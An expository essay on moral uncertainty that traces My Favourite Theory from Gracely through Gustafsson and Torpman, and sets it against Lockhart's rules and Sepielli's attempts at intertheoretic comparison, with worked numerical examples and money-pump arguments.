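# Olle Torpman's My Favourite Theory and Its Precursors: Gracely, Lockhart and Sepielli

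## The question of moral uncertainty, and Gracely's rule of acting on the most likely theory

My Favourite Theory is a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Under the rule, a person may do whatever the theory they find most credible permits, regardless of the other theories. Two Swedish philosophers, Johan E. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, defended it in "In Defence of My Favourite Theory", published in the *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* in 2014. They ask what someone who cares about acting morally may choose when the theories that person takes seriously disagree. They found only one earlier defender of the rule, Edward Gracely, who proposed it in 1996.

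Catholic theologians were already arguing over this question in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. The Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more permissive, and held for instance that one may take an action if the principle permitting it is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the subject towards the end of the twentieth century, often in connection with abortion, and it has received sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

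### Moral uncertainty and scales of value

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, introduce the problem with the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She can have a pleasant meal in a restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. If Alice doubts that the nets will reach the children, her uncertainty is descriptive, and better information about the charity would remove it. But even if she knew exactly what the money would do, she might not know whether she has to give it away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty, which more information about bed nets would not resolve.

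Philosophers describe Alice's uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. She might have a credence of .6 in a theory on which the meal is permissible and .4 in a theory on which it is wrong. These numbers measure how likely she thinks each theory is to be true, not how wrong the meal would be if the stricter theory were true. Moral theories differ in how much information they give about degrees of wrongness.

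Some theories only rank options. Such a theory might rank giving the whole £20 first, giving half of it second and the restaurant third, without specifying how much better the first is than the second. Its scale is ordinal, so any numbers in the right order represent it, whether 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. Other theories have an interval scale, which also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between options. If the numbers 5, 4 and 1 represent such a theory, the gap between the second and third options is three times as large as the gap between the first and second. We can multiply all the numbers by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, and they will still represent the same theory, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. For example, doubling 5, 4 and 1 and adding ten gives 20, 18 and 12, where the gaps are 2 and 6, and the second gap is still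 three times as large as the first.

An interval scale allows comparisons of differences within one theory. It is not enough for intertheoretic comparisons, which claim that a difference on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference on another. Those also require a way to relate the two theories' units.

### Gracely's argument

Philosophers spend much of their effort working out which ethical system has the most in its favour. In *On the Noncomparability of Judgments Made by Different Ethical Theories* (1996), Edward Gracely observes that success in this would not show that anyone should act on the winning system. Suppose the system most likely to be correct modestly supports some action, while a less plausible system strongly condemns it. One person might go ahead because the best available theory favours the action. Another might hold back out of caution, reasoning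 that such a strong condemnation counts for something even if it probably rests on a mistake.

Gracely sides with the person who goes ahead. The cautious person has to judge that the condemnation is stronger than the support, but each strength is measured by the standards of one theory. Gracely holds that the conceptions of the moral world in different ethical frameworks are too different for their degrees of support and opposition to have a common measure, and there is no scale of wrongness outside all theories. The comparison is therefore "intrinsically invalid". Without it, the agent knows only how likely each theory is and what each recommends, and Gracely concludes that one should act on the most defensible system.

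Gracely's example sets total utilitarianism against a person-affecting theory. On total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, including the well-being of people who would exist only because of the choice. On a person-affecting theory, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Suppose a policy would make people now alive somewhat less comfortable but lead to a million additional happy lives. Rejecting it would be an enormous loss on total utilitarianism, while adopting it would be mildly bad on the person-affecting theory. If Gracely is right, someone who leans towards the person-affecting theory can't justify adopting the policy on the grounds that more is at stake if total utilitarianism is true, because the two theories share no scale on which to compare the loss with the discomfort.

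This pair is hard for a sceptic, however. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is obvious for a very similar pair. A utilitarianism that counts only people who already exist agrees with total utilitarianism in every choice that affects nobody else. It therefore seems natural to give a benefit to an existing person the same weight on both theories, and to measure the million new lives in that unit. Andrew Sepielli, whose work Gustafsson and Torpman discuss, later looked to this kind of agreement for a method of comparing theories. A defender of Gracely can reply that the agreement is superficial, because the total utilitarian values an existing person's happiness as part of a sum, whereas the person-affecting theorist values it because it is good for that person. It is not clear that two theories share a unit just because they rank the same options in the same order.

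The last step of the argument is open to a different doubt. If nobody can compare strengths across theories, a rule for moral uncertainty cannot rely on such comparisons, but it need not be Gracely's rule. Lockhart considered a rule that adds up credence across theories and chooses the option most likely to be right. Brian Hedden also thinks the problem of comparison is insoluble and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, concludes that credences in moral theories have no bearing on what a person ought to do. For Hedden, that depends on the true morality and the person's beliefs about non-moral facts. Gracely's premise is thus compatible with at least three positions, and choosing between them requires further argument.

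James Hudson had doubted that such comparisons make sense before Gracely did. In "Subjectivization in Ethics," a 1989 article that Gracely cites, Hudson gave pleasure and self-realization as two values that plainly had no common measure. MacAskill and colleagues answer him with a case about a person's own good. Rebecca has equal credence in two accounts of what makes her life go well, one based on pleasure and the other on self-realization. She can choose a decadent life with almost no self-realization or a life of secluded study with almost no pleasure. She can also take a middle path that gives her nearly as much of both, missing only one cocktail and one morning of contemplation. They think it is clear that she should take the middle path. Gracely's rule, adapted to prudence, would exclude it because each account ranks one of the extremes slightly higher.

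The intuition about Rebecca is hard to resist, but it doesn't establish that the accounts are fully comparable. One can reach the verdict by noticing that the middle path gives up very little of the value available on each account. This reasoning uses each account's own scale and assumes that the whole range of one matters roughly as much as the whole range of the other. That assumption is itself a crude comparison, and Lockhart later turned something like it into a principle.

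### The first version of My Favourite Theory

Lockhart (2000, p. 42), who rejected Gracely's rule, gave it the name "My Favourite Theory". Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, describes the name as disparaging, but Gustafsson and Torpman adopted it anyway. Gustafsson also observes that many people already live by something like the rule, in that they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

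Gracely's formula was to find the theory most likely to be right and "to act in accord with its dictates". In the first version that Gustafsson and Torpman give, an option is a morally conscientious choice for a person in a situation if and only if the moral theory most credible to that person permits it. One change is that this version refers to what a theory permits, where Gracely wrote of its dictates. A theory often leaves several options open. If Alice's favourite theory allows her either to give the £20 away or to spend it on dinner, it dictates neither, but a rule about what the theory permits still covers her case.

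The other change is that the 2014 rule concerns what a person who cares about acting morally may choose in light of their credences. Whether it is right for Alice to go to the restaurant still depends on which moral theory is true, not on her beliefs, so she may follow her favourite theory and act wrongly if it is false. Several options in one situation can each be a "morally conscientious choice", just as several can be permissible. MacAskill and colleagues use "appropriate" for a closely related idea, which they define by what a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer.

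Some philosophers are suspicious of this kind of conscientiousness. Brian Weatherson argues that being moved by the wish to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a sort of fetish, since a good person cares about the things that actually matter. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, is that people do not know the true moral principles and have to decide somehow. It seems at least somewhat better to do what one believes to be right than what one believes to be wrong, and Gustafsson and Torpman's question makes sense only if that is so. The first version still leaves some questions open, such as what to do when two theories are equally credible, and they resolve these later in the paper.

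### The Different Stakes case

A standard objection to the rule is that it ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Gustafsson and Torpman present this objection with a case called Different Stakes, in which a person must choose between two options, *a*1 and *a*2, and divides their credence between two theories.

| Option | Likelier theory (credence .51) | Less likely theory (credence .49) |
|---|---|---|
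| *a*1 | slightly nasty | saintly |
| *a*2 | merely okay | terrible |

My Favourite Theory selects *a*2, because on the likelier theory *a*2 is okay and *a*1 is slightly nasty. Most readers will feel that *a*1 is the better choice. A difference of .02 in credence seems trivial compared with the difference between a saintly act and a terrible one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more concrete case with the same structure. Someone has a credence of .49 that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and can benefit a human being very slightly by doing those animals massive harm. It seems reckless to do this just because the animals probably lack moral standing.

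The objection gets part of its force from how people handle descriptive uncertainty. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor, Jill, treats a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without quite curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is lethal, and Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose the partial cure has a value of 90, the complete cure 100 and the patient's death −100. If Jill thinks it very slightly more likely that B is the cure, at .51, the expected value of B is .51 × 100 − .49 × 100 = 2, against 90 for A. She would be a dreadful doctor if she acted on the more likely hypothesis and prescribed B. A defender of My Favourite Theory therefore needs to explain why moral uncertainty should be different.

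The account is that Jill has only one scale. The same moral outlook measures the cure, the relief and the death, and so the figures 100, 90 and −100 belong together. In Different Stakes there are two scales and nothing obvious to join them. Gustafsson brings this out by restating the objection in numbers. On the likelier theory, going up has a value of 5 and going down a value of 4. On the less likely theory, going up has a value of 1 and going down a value of 4. With credences of .51 and .49, the expected moral value of each option, that is, its value on each theory weighted by credence and summed, is:

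- up: .51 × 5 + .49 × 1 = 3.04
- down: .51 × 4 + .49 × 4 = 4

Going down wins clearly, and My Favourite Theory, which selects going up, appears to be in trouble. But the likelier theory has an interval scale, so 15 and 12 represent it exactly as well as 5 and 4. With those numbers the sums come out differently:

- up: .51 × 15 + .49 × 1 = 8.14
- down: .51 × 12 + .49 × 4 = 8.08

Now going up wins, although neither the theories nor the person's credences in them have changed. The verdict flips once the multiplier passes about 2.9, and nothing in either theory determines what the multiplier should be. The objection depends on the claim that three units on the less likely theory are more than one unit on the likelier theory, which is already an intertheoretic comparison.

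Gustafsson compares the situation to foreign exchange, where pounds and kronor have an exchange rate even though there is no world currency to measure both against. This is a useful correction to Gracely's argument, at least where that argument rests on the lack of a scale outside all theories. Such a scale would be sufficient for comparing theories, but it is not necessary. The objector does need a non-arbitrary rate between two theories, which moral theories seldom provide.

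Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Average utilitarians want the highest average well-being, while total utilitarians want the highest sum. The obvious exchange rate counts one unit of average well-being as equal to one unit of total well-being. Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, applies this rate to a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. A person who maximizes expected value at that rate must favour the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999 per cent confident in average utilitarianism. Few people would accept this, and any other rate looks chosen to avoid the result.

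Gustafsson and Torpman's original case describes the acts in words, where the restatement uses numbers, and it is persuasive partly because of those words. "Terrible" and "slightly nasty" belong to a shared vocabulary, and readers naturally place them on a single scale. If Gracely is right, "terrible" can mean only that the act ranks very low according to its own theory, and the table does not show that more is at stake on one side. Ordinary speech gives the objector some support, though. MacAskill and colleagues point out that people readily say that one person finds extramarital sex a minor wrong while another finds it an abomination, which seems to compare the two moral outlooks. A sceptic may answer that people who say this are describing only where each person ranks the act among other wrongs.

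Critics have less to prove than defenders, because they need only one pair of theories with a non-arbitrary exchange rate to build a case like Different Stakes that does count against My Favourite Theory. Defenders of the general rule need comparison to fail for every pair of theories, and examples such as average and total utilitarianism show at most that it sometimes fails, as MacAskill and colleagues note. Defenders could retreat to a narrower rule that applies only where theories are not comparable. If no comparison is ever possible, the objection from stakes fails, and critics need an argument that does not depend on comparison. Gustafsson eventually found such an argument himself and gave up the rule in 2022.

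## Lockhart's two rules: the option most likely to be right, and the highest expected rightness

One can argue against My Favourite Theory without comparing stakes by adding up credences. A person's favourite theory can be more credible than each of its rivals but much less credible than all of them together. Ted Lockhart relied on such totals in 1992, when he defended a rule close to the one philosophers now call My Favourite Option, and again in his 2000 book. Weatherson's 2002 review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, gives the book's main principle as performing the actions that "we are maximally confident are morally permissible". Gustafsson credits the name "My Favourite Option" to the 2014 paper, not to Lockhart.

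### Doing what is most likely to be permissible

To apply the rule, a person adds up their credence in all the theories that permit an option, does the same for the alternatives, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose a woman considering an abortion is 90 per cent confident that it is permissible and certain that continuing the pregnancy is. The rule favours continuing, because 1 is more than .9. Lockhart accepts this implication, although Weatherson allows that there may be an exception for extreme fetal deformity. Under the first version of My Favourite Theory, all that matters is whether the woman's favourite theory permits the abortion, so a doubt of 10 per cent would make no difference.

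A parallel argument seems to require large donations to famine relief, since many people have some doubt about keeping the money but hardly anyone doubts that giving it is permissible. Lockhart resists this conclusion for people who think it probable enough that giving away so much would be very wrong, given their strong obligations to themselves and to those closest to them. Weatherson applies the argument from doubt to meat, which Lockhart does not discuss. On this argument, anyone who is certain that tofu is permissible and slightly unsure about sirloin should order the tofu. Lockhart's answer about charity would be hard to adapt here, since few people suspect that they have a duty to eat sirloin.

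Lockhart calls the rule a norm of rational action. He likens someone who goes against their own moral judgement and turns out to have acted rightly to a gambler who stakes everything on a long shot and wins. Weatherson replies with the case of Jane, who is on her way to visit a sick friend when a stranger convinces her that morality requires her to visit whichever patient most needs company. She visits her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. If the stranger was wrong, Jane did the right thing out of care for her friend, and Weatherson doubts that anyone can criticize her action, although she broke Lockhart's rule. The example is an equally strong objection to any rule for conscientious choice under moral uncertainty, including My Favourite Theory.

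### The nine-theory case and the moral money pump

Critics can use My Favourite Option to object to My Favourite Theory without appealing to the stakes. Suppose that a person has a credence of .2 in a theory that requires *a*1, and a credence of .1 in each of eight other theories, all of which require *a*2. My Favourite Theory selects *a*1 because the most credible theory requires it, even though *a*1 has only a .2 chance of being right and *a*2 has a .8 chance.

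Gustafsson and Torpman reply that the rule behind this objection has a worse defect. They consider three equally credible theories, which value three options as follows:

| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *a*2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *a*3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In a choice between *a*1 and *a*2, T2 and T3 favour *a*2, which therefore has a two-thirds chance of being right. T1 and T2 favour *a*3 over *a*2, and T1 and T3 favour *a*1 over *a*3. My Favourite Option thus selects *a*2 over *a*1, *a*3 over *a*2, and *a*1 over *a*3, which is a cycle.

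This exposes the person to a moral money pump. Someone who starts with *a*1 and follows the rule will swap it for *a*2, and then swap *a*2 for *a*3. Suppose they are then offered a version of *a*1 with .1 less value on every theory. It is still better than *a*3 on T1, at 1.9 against 1, and on T3, at .9 against 0, so the person accepts. They end up with something worse on all three theories than what they started with. They knew throughout that the original *a*1 was better than this version, because their moral uncertainty did not extend to that question.

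The same table shows that the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that whether one option is preferable to another should not depend on whether a third is available. When all three options are available, each is best on exactly one theory, so they are equally likely to be right and the person may choose any of them. If *a*3 becomes unavailable, *a*2 has a two-thirds chance of being right and *a*1 only one third. The person is then no longer permitted to choose *a*1, although nothing about *a*1 or *a*2 has changed.

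My Favourite Theory avoids the cycle if one theory is even slightly more credible than the others. With credences of .34, .33 and .33, a person follows T1 and keeps *a*1 by turning down the first swap, while My Favourite Option still leads to the cycle. Exact ties are also a problem for the first version of My Favourite Theory, and Gustafsson and Torpman later used the money pump to revise it.

Gustafsson argues that principles weaker than My Favourite Option lead to the same kind of cycle, just as supermajority voting produces the paradoxes of majority voting, only more rarely. One such principle is that a person should not choose what is very probably wrong over what is very probably right. Five theories with a credence of .2 each show the problem. Let T1 rank five options in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and let each further theory move the first option on the previous list to the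 end, so that T2 ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *a*. Four of the five theories then rank *a* above *b*, four rank *b* above *c*, and so on until four rank *e* above *a*. Each of these rankings has a total credence of .8, the same as *a*2 has in the nine-theory case.

The intuition about the nine theories could have another basis. In reply to a similar argument by Gustafsson, MacAskill and colleagues deny that they rely on a general ban on almost certain wrongdoing. They could hardly accept one, because they think people should maximize expected value where theories are comparable, and an option that is almost certainly wrong can have the highest expected value. They can still favour *a*2 by assuming that roughly as much is at stake on each of the nine theories, but this introduces an intertheoretic comparison, which the case was meant to avoid. For theories that are not comparable, they use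 rules modelled on voting, and they accept that these can produce cycles too.

### How much a money pump proves

Defenders of rival rules disagree about how strong such arguments are, and two of them have taken different positions at different times. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) use a money pump against My Favourite Option. Their character Ursula makes three swaps of the same kind and ends up with an option that is one unit worse on every theory than the one she started with. They add that she could keep swapping until she has something very bad.

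In a note, MacAskill and Ord also give the usual reply. If Ursula does not know which offers are coming, her loss is due to ignorance and is no evidence against her rule. If she does know, she can reason backwards from the last offer. In the table above, a person who foresees eventually exchanging *a*3 for the worsened *a*1 will treat the second offer as a choice between *a*2 and the worsened *a*1. T2 and T3 favour *a*2, so the person keeps it and avoids ending up with an option that is worse than the original on every theory. They think this reply works in simple cases, but they credit the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with showing that it fails in more complex ones.

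Two years later, writing with Krister Bykvist, they described money-pump arguments as "of dubious cogency". By then they were defending their own voting rules against the objection that the best option could change when an unchosen option was removed. MacAskill and colleagues cite Arif Ahmed, who argues that agents with cyclical preferences across different choices can avoid exploitation by regulating their own behaviour. Gustafsson replies that a very minimal form of backward reasoning is enough to defeat Ahmed's defence.

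Even if foresight always prevented the loss, a person with cyclical preferences would refuse the second offer for an odd reason. They think *a*3 is more likely to be right than *a*2, and refuse only because of what they expect to do next. The violation of independence also remains, because it doesn't involve a series of choices. MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious the violation is, since a similar defect in elections encourages people to misreport their preferences, which moral theories can't do.

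### Weighing rightness by degree

My Favourite Option treats every wrong act alike, whether a minor lapse or an atrocity. Lockhart therefore amends his first rule for cases in which moral rightness comes in degrees, and holds that people should then choose the option with the highest expected rightness, his version of expected moral value. Lockhart (2000) proposes that people should sometimes act against what they feel to be morally right, and the amended rule can require an option that a person is certain is wrong.

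An example from MacAskill and Ord shows how. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human being called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She is certain that she should maximize total welfare, but she has a credence of .5 that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and .5 that it counts as much as a human being's. Giving Anne the whole vial produces 50 units of welfare for Anne and none for Charlotte. Splitting it produces 49 for each, and giving it all to Charlotte produces 100 for her and none for Anne. The expected values are:

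- all to Anne: .5 × 50 + .5 × 50 = 50
- split: .5 × 49 + .5 × 98 = 73.5
- all to Charlotte: .5 × 0 + .5 × 100 = 50

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, since each ranks some other option higher. My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory therefore exclude it and allow Susan to give the whole vial to either patient, though most people would surely split it. The calculation is easy because both views assign the same value to Anne's welfare, which provides a common unit.

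Degrees of rightness also change the argument about charity. MacAskill and Ord consider Peter Singer's conclusion that people in affluent countries must give away a large part of their income. They put the cost of doing as much good as saving a poor child's life at about $3,400. They suggest that, on the common-sense view, it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much on even a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child. They infer that at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so a credence of 10 per cent in his conclusion is enough to make keeping the money inappropriate. Under My Favourite Option, someone who put the other 90 per cent in the view that they should spend the money on themselves would keep it. But the figure of ten assumes that a distant child matters as much on Singer's view as a drowning child does on the common-sense view, and expected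 rightness can't be calculated without some such comparison.

### The Principle of Equity among Moral Theories

Lockhart's general answer to this difficulty is the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, we should treat the best available option on each theory as equally right, and likewise the worst. If a theory ranks all the options equally, we should treat them all as maximally right on that theory. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the principle with two equally credible theories:

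| Option | T1 | T2 | T2 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With the original numbers, C has the highest expected value, at 50, against 49.5 for B and 5 for A. But T2's figures are larger only because of how someone chose to write the theory down. After rescaling, B has an expected value of 9, while A and C have 5 each. The principle thus selects B, the compromise that is nearly best on both theories, which neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option can do.

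Maximising expected rightness does not help critics of My Favourite Theory in Different Stakes, where an act is saintly on one theory and slightly nasty on a marginally likelier one. There are only two options, so the option each theory ranks higher gets 1 and the other gets 0. The expected rightness of *a*2 is .51 × 1 + .49 × 0 = .51, and that of *a*1 is .49. Lockhart's method therefore agrees with My Favourite Theory in a case that was supposed to show that stakes matter. It does so because rescaling makes the difference between "saintly" and "terrible", however large it is, equal to the difference between "merely okay" and "slightly nasty".

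This happens in every choice between two options. An option's expected rightness then depends only on the total credence of the theories that favour it, so the principle gives the same verdicts as My Favourite Option. It selects *a*2 in the nine-theory case, by .8 to .2. If the offers come one pair at a time, it also leads a person round the cycle of *a*1, *a*2 and *a*3 to the worsened *a*1.

With three or more options, the verdict can depend on an option that nobody would choose. As an illustration, suppose that a person has a credence of .6 in T1, which values *a* at 10 and *b* at 9, and a credence of .4 in T2, which values *a* at 0 and *b* at 10. If these are the only options, *a* wins by .6 to .4. Now add an option *c*, with a value of 0 on T1 and 5 on T2. The scale for T1 has to stretch from 0 to 10, so that *b* gets .9 on it:

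- *a*: .6 × 1 + .4 × 0 = .6
- *b*: .6 × .9 + .4 × 1 = .94
- *c*: .6 × 0 + .4 × .5 = .2

Now *b* wins easily. Before *c* was available, the gap between best and worst was 1 on T1 and 10 on T2, so the principle treated one unit on T1 as equal to ten units on T2. With *c* available, it treats one unit on T1 as equal to one unit on T2. These equivalences cannot both be true if they are supposed to be facts about how the two theories compare.

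### Sepielli's objections and Lockhart's defence

Andrew Sepielli criticized the principle twice, and Gustafsson and Torpman adopt his objections. *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (Sepielli 2006) finds the book generally convincing but the principle implausible, because it treats theories equally even when more rightness is at stake in a situation on one theory than on another. A choice between two brands of soap may be trivial on one theory and grave on another, yet the principle gives both theories the same range of rightness. Sepielli also asked how Lockhart's framework could represent theories on which some acts go beyond duty, or on which one kind of consideration always takes priority over another.

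Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, made four further objections to the principle. First, it lets the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available. Second, it can assign inconsistent moral values. The example with *c* shows both problems. Third, it can lead to a course of action dominated by another. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, traces this to the inconsistency: because the exchange rate changes from one situation to the next, a person can knowingly follow a course that is worse than some alternative on every theory they take seriously. Sepielli's fourth objection is that the principle is arbitrary.

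Another of Lockhart's amendments, reported by Weatherson, partly answers the problem of dominated courses. Under it, people should maximize the expected rightness of whole courses of action, not of single acts. Someone who compares all the possible series of swaps at once will never choose the one that ends in the worsened *a*1, because keeping *a*1 is better on every theory. The amendment helps only a person who foresees the offers and sticks to the chosen course.

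Lockhart responds to the charge that the principle is arbitrary by appealing to fairness. He suggests that it is a rule of fair competition among moral theories, like the democratic rule that every qualified voter's vote counts equally, however strongly the voter feels. MacAskill and colleagues report two replies by Sepielli. The first is that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if little is at stake on a theory, we should represent it that way. The second is that even if we ought to treat theories equally in some sense, Lockhart has not explained why we should equalize the best and worst options rather than, for instance, the distance between the best option and the average.

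MacAskill and colleagues think that fairness makes more sense if the principle is only a way of reaching a decision when theories are not comparable. In that case, there is no fact about how much is at stake on one theory relative to another, so the principle cannot misrepresent it, and a changing exchange rate is not a contradiction. This is probably the best version of Lockhart's proposal, but anyone who defends it must accept Gustafsson and Torpman's point that there are no relative stakes for My Favourite Theory to ignore. MacAskill and colleagues also prefer to equalize the variance of each theory's values, meaning how far they spread around their average. As Gustafsson points out, this gives the same results as Lockhart's principle when there are only two options, so it also gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory in Different Stakes.

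Sepielli considered, but did not endorse, a version of the principle that equalizes the best and worst conceivable options instead of the best and worst available ones. The exchange rate would then stay the same across situations, and adding *c* could not reverse the verdict. But total utilitarianism has no best conceivable option, because it is always possible to add another happy person, so this version does not apply to one of the theories people most often want to compare.

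Equalizing the extremes also causes trouble when theories have upper and lower limits. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at the door by telling a lie. She has a credence of .99 in a form of utilitarianism and .01 in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and recognizes hardly any differences among wrong acts. The utilitarian scale runs from forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony to saving 10 billion lives. Equalizing the extremes makes her lie as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing those 10 billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one. She would have to tell the murderer the truth even if her credence in absolutism were only .000001 per cent.

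## Sepielli's attempts to compare moral theories, and the objections to them

Andrew Sepielli agrees with Lockhart that people should maximize expected value when they are morally uncertain, but disagrees about where the exchange rates between theories should come from. In his 2018 chapter *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, he calls Lockhart's Principle of Equity an "exogenous" solution because it imposes a constraint on the theories from outside. Such a principle produces comparisons whether or not the theories are really comparable. What a person ought to do would then depend partly on which principle they had picked, and that choice seems irrelevant. Sepielli wants an endogenous solution, which appeals to features of the theories themselves. If there is one, critics of My Favourite Theory can state the objection from Different Stakes without an arbitrary exchange rate.

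Sepielli's approach is modelled on decisions under ordinary risk. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in 20 years, and a million-dollar device would deflect it. We should obviously build the device, even though it will almost certainly turn out to be a waste of money. On any moral outlook that a decision-maker is likely to find plausible, the loss of a million dollars is tiny compared with the loss of humanity, so there is a rough common scale. Sepielli looked for something that could supply such a scale when the uncertainty is about morality itself.

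### Background rankings

Sepielli published a first attempt in 2009, and the philosopher Jacob Ross had briefly considered a similar idea in 2006. Sepielli's later illustration is a person who is unsure whether to buy factory-farmed meat. This person is certain that buying it does a little good, because it slightly raises farm workers' wages. But they suspect that mistreating cows and pigs is morally equivalent to mistreating human beings. They are also confident about how three other acts compare:

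- A: harmlessly driving up the wages of unskilled workers
- B: buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat
- C: subsidizing the cruel treatment of human beings

Suppose that on two moral theories, A is slightly better than B, and B is far better than C. The theories differ only over where buying factory-farmed meat belongs in this ranking. On Theory 1 it is equivalent to A, and on Theory 2 it is equivalent to C. Sepielli thought the shared ranking put both theories on one scale. Choosing the meat over B is then a small gain on Theory 1 and an enormous loss on Theory 2.

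Suppose, for example, that A has a value of 1, B a value of 0 and C a value of −100, and that the person has a credence of .9 in Theory 1 and .1 in Theory 2. The expected value of buying the meat is .9 × 1 + .1 × (−100) = −9.1, and that of abstaining is 0, so the person should abstain. Under My Favourite Theory, however, they may eat the meat and must not abstain, because Theory 1 ranks eating it higher. With these values, abstaining is the better choice whenever the person's credence in Theory 2 is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

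Hedden sets out the general method in *Does MITE Make Right?* ("MITE" is short for "maximizing intertheoretic expectation", Hedden's term for maximizing expected moral value across theories.) One finds three options that both theories rank in the same order, with the same ratio between the two gaps in value between them. One then gives each option the same number on both theories and fills in the rest of each scale from there. Two shared numbers are enough to fix an interval scale, and the third is used to check that the theories agree about proportions as well as order.

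Gustafsson and Torpman objected that some pairs of theories have no such ranking in common. This limits the method's scope, but would matter little to a critic who needs only one pair of comparable theories. They also objected that the method is inconsistent, and Toby Ord and Hedden made similar objections.

### Agreement about proportions

Two theories can agree that one gap is three times as large as another and still disagree about how large both gaps are. Hedden demonstrates this with average and total utilitarianism, using worlds that contain one or two people:

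| World | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A: one person with happiness 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: one person with happiness 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: one person with happiness 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D: two people with happiness 10 each | 10 | 20 |
| E: two people with happiness 4 each | 4 | 8 |
| F: two people with happiness 2 each | 2 | 4 |

On both theories, the gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C. If this means that each gap is the same size on both theories, one unit of average happiness is worth one unit of total happiness. But on both theories, the gap between D and E is also three times the gap between E and F. By the same reasoning, the 6 units between D and E on the average view are worth the 12 units between them on the total view. One unit of average happiness would then be worth two units of total happiness, which contradicts the first result.

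Worlds with other populations give other rates, and the choice of rate matters a great deal in practice. If the rate is based on one-person worlds, only someone almost certain of average utilitarianism can reject Hedden's policy of quadrupling the population and halving average happiness. Confidence above two-thirds is enough to reject it if the rate is based on worlds of 6 billion people, and confidence above one-third is enough if it is based on worlds of 24 billion. The theories agree on how to rank worlds of the same population, whatever its size, and the method gives no reason to prefer the rate from one size over another.

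In the 2018 chapter, Sepielli accepts the objection, says that the proposal "will not work", and credits Hedden's article and a 2008 personal communication from Ord. Tarsney finds the same concession on pages 180 and 181 of Sepielli's 2010 doctoral thesis and gives the same reason for it, that different shared rankings can lead to inconsistent comparisons. Hedden also reports that Sepielli disavowed the method in 2010. Sepielli had therefore given up the proposal four years before Gustafsson and Torpman attacked it.

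### The three-theory counterexample

With only two theories, someone might still try to save the method by choosing one shared ranking and ignoring the others. Gustafsson and Torpman's counterexample uses three theories, which disagree about lying, stealing and adultery. In the following illustration of such a case, each number is the wrongness of a single act in that theory's own units, and every further act of the same kind is equally wrong.

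| Act | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one lie | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| one theft | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| one act of adultery | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consider only choices between committing a given wrong never, once or twice. T1 and T3 both rank telling no lies above telling one and telling one above telling two, with equal gaps. T2 is indifferent to lying and has no such ranking. If the shared ranking makes the gaps equal, a lie is as bad on T1 as on T3. Writing *u*1 for the size of T1's unit, and so on, two of T1's units equal one of T3's. The same reasoning applies to stealing, which only T1 and T2 condemn, and to adultery, which only T2 and T3 condemn:

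- lying: *u*3 = 2*u*1
- stealing: *u*1 = 2*u*2
- adultery: *u*2 = 2*u*3

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives *u*3 = 2*u*1 = 4*u*2 = 8*u*3. This is possible only if *u*3 is zero. The other units are then zero too, so no lie, theft or adultery is any worse than doing nothing wrong. Choosing between rankings doesn't help, because each pair of theories shares only one ranking of this kind.

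Gustafsson and Torpman conclude that no moral theories can be compared. This is too strong, because their derivation relies on the premise that two theories with a shared ranking must have equal gaps, which one can reject. By analogy, suppose that a cup of coffee costs twice as much as a newspaper in both Britain and Sweden. It does not follow that coffee is equally expensive in the two countries. Anyone who worked out exchange rates by assuming that it is would soon reach a contradiction, but there is still an exchange rate between pounds and kronor.

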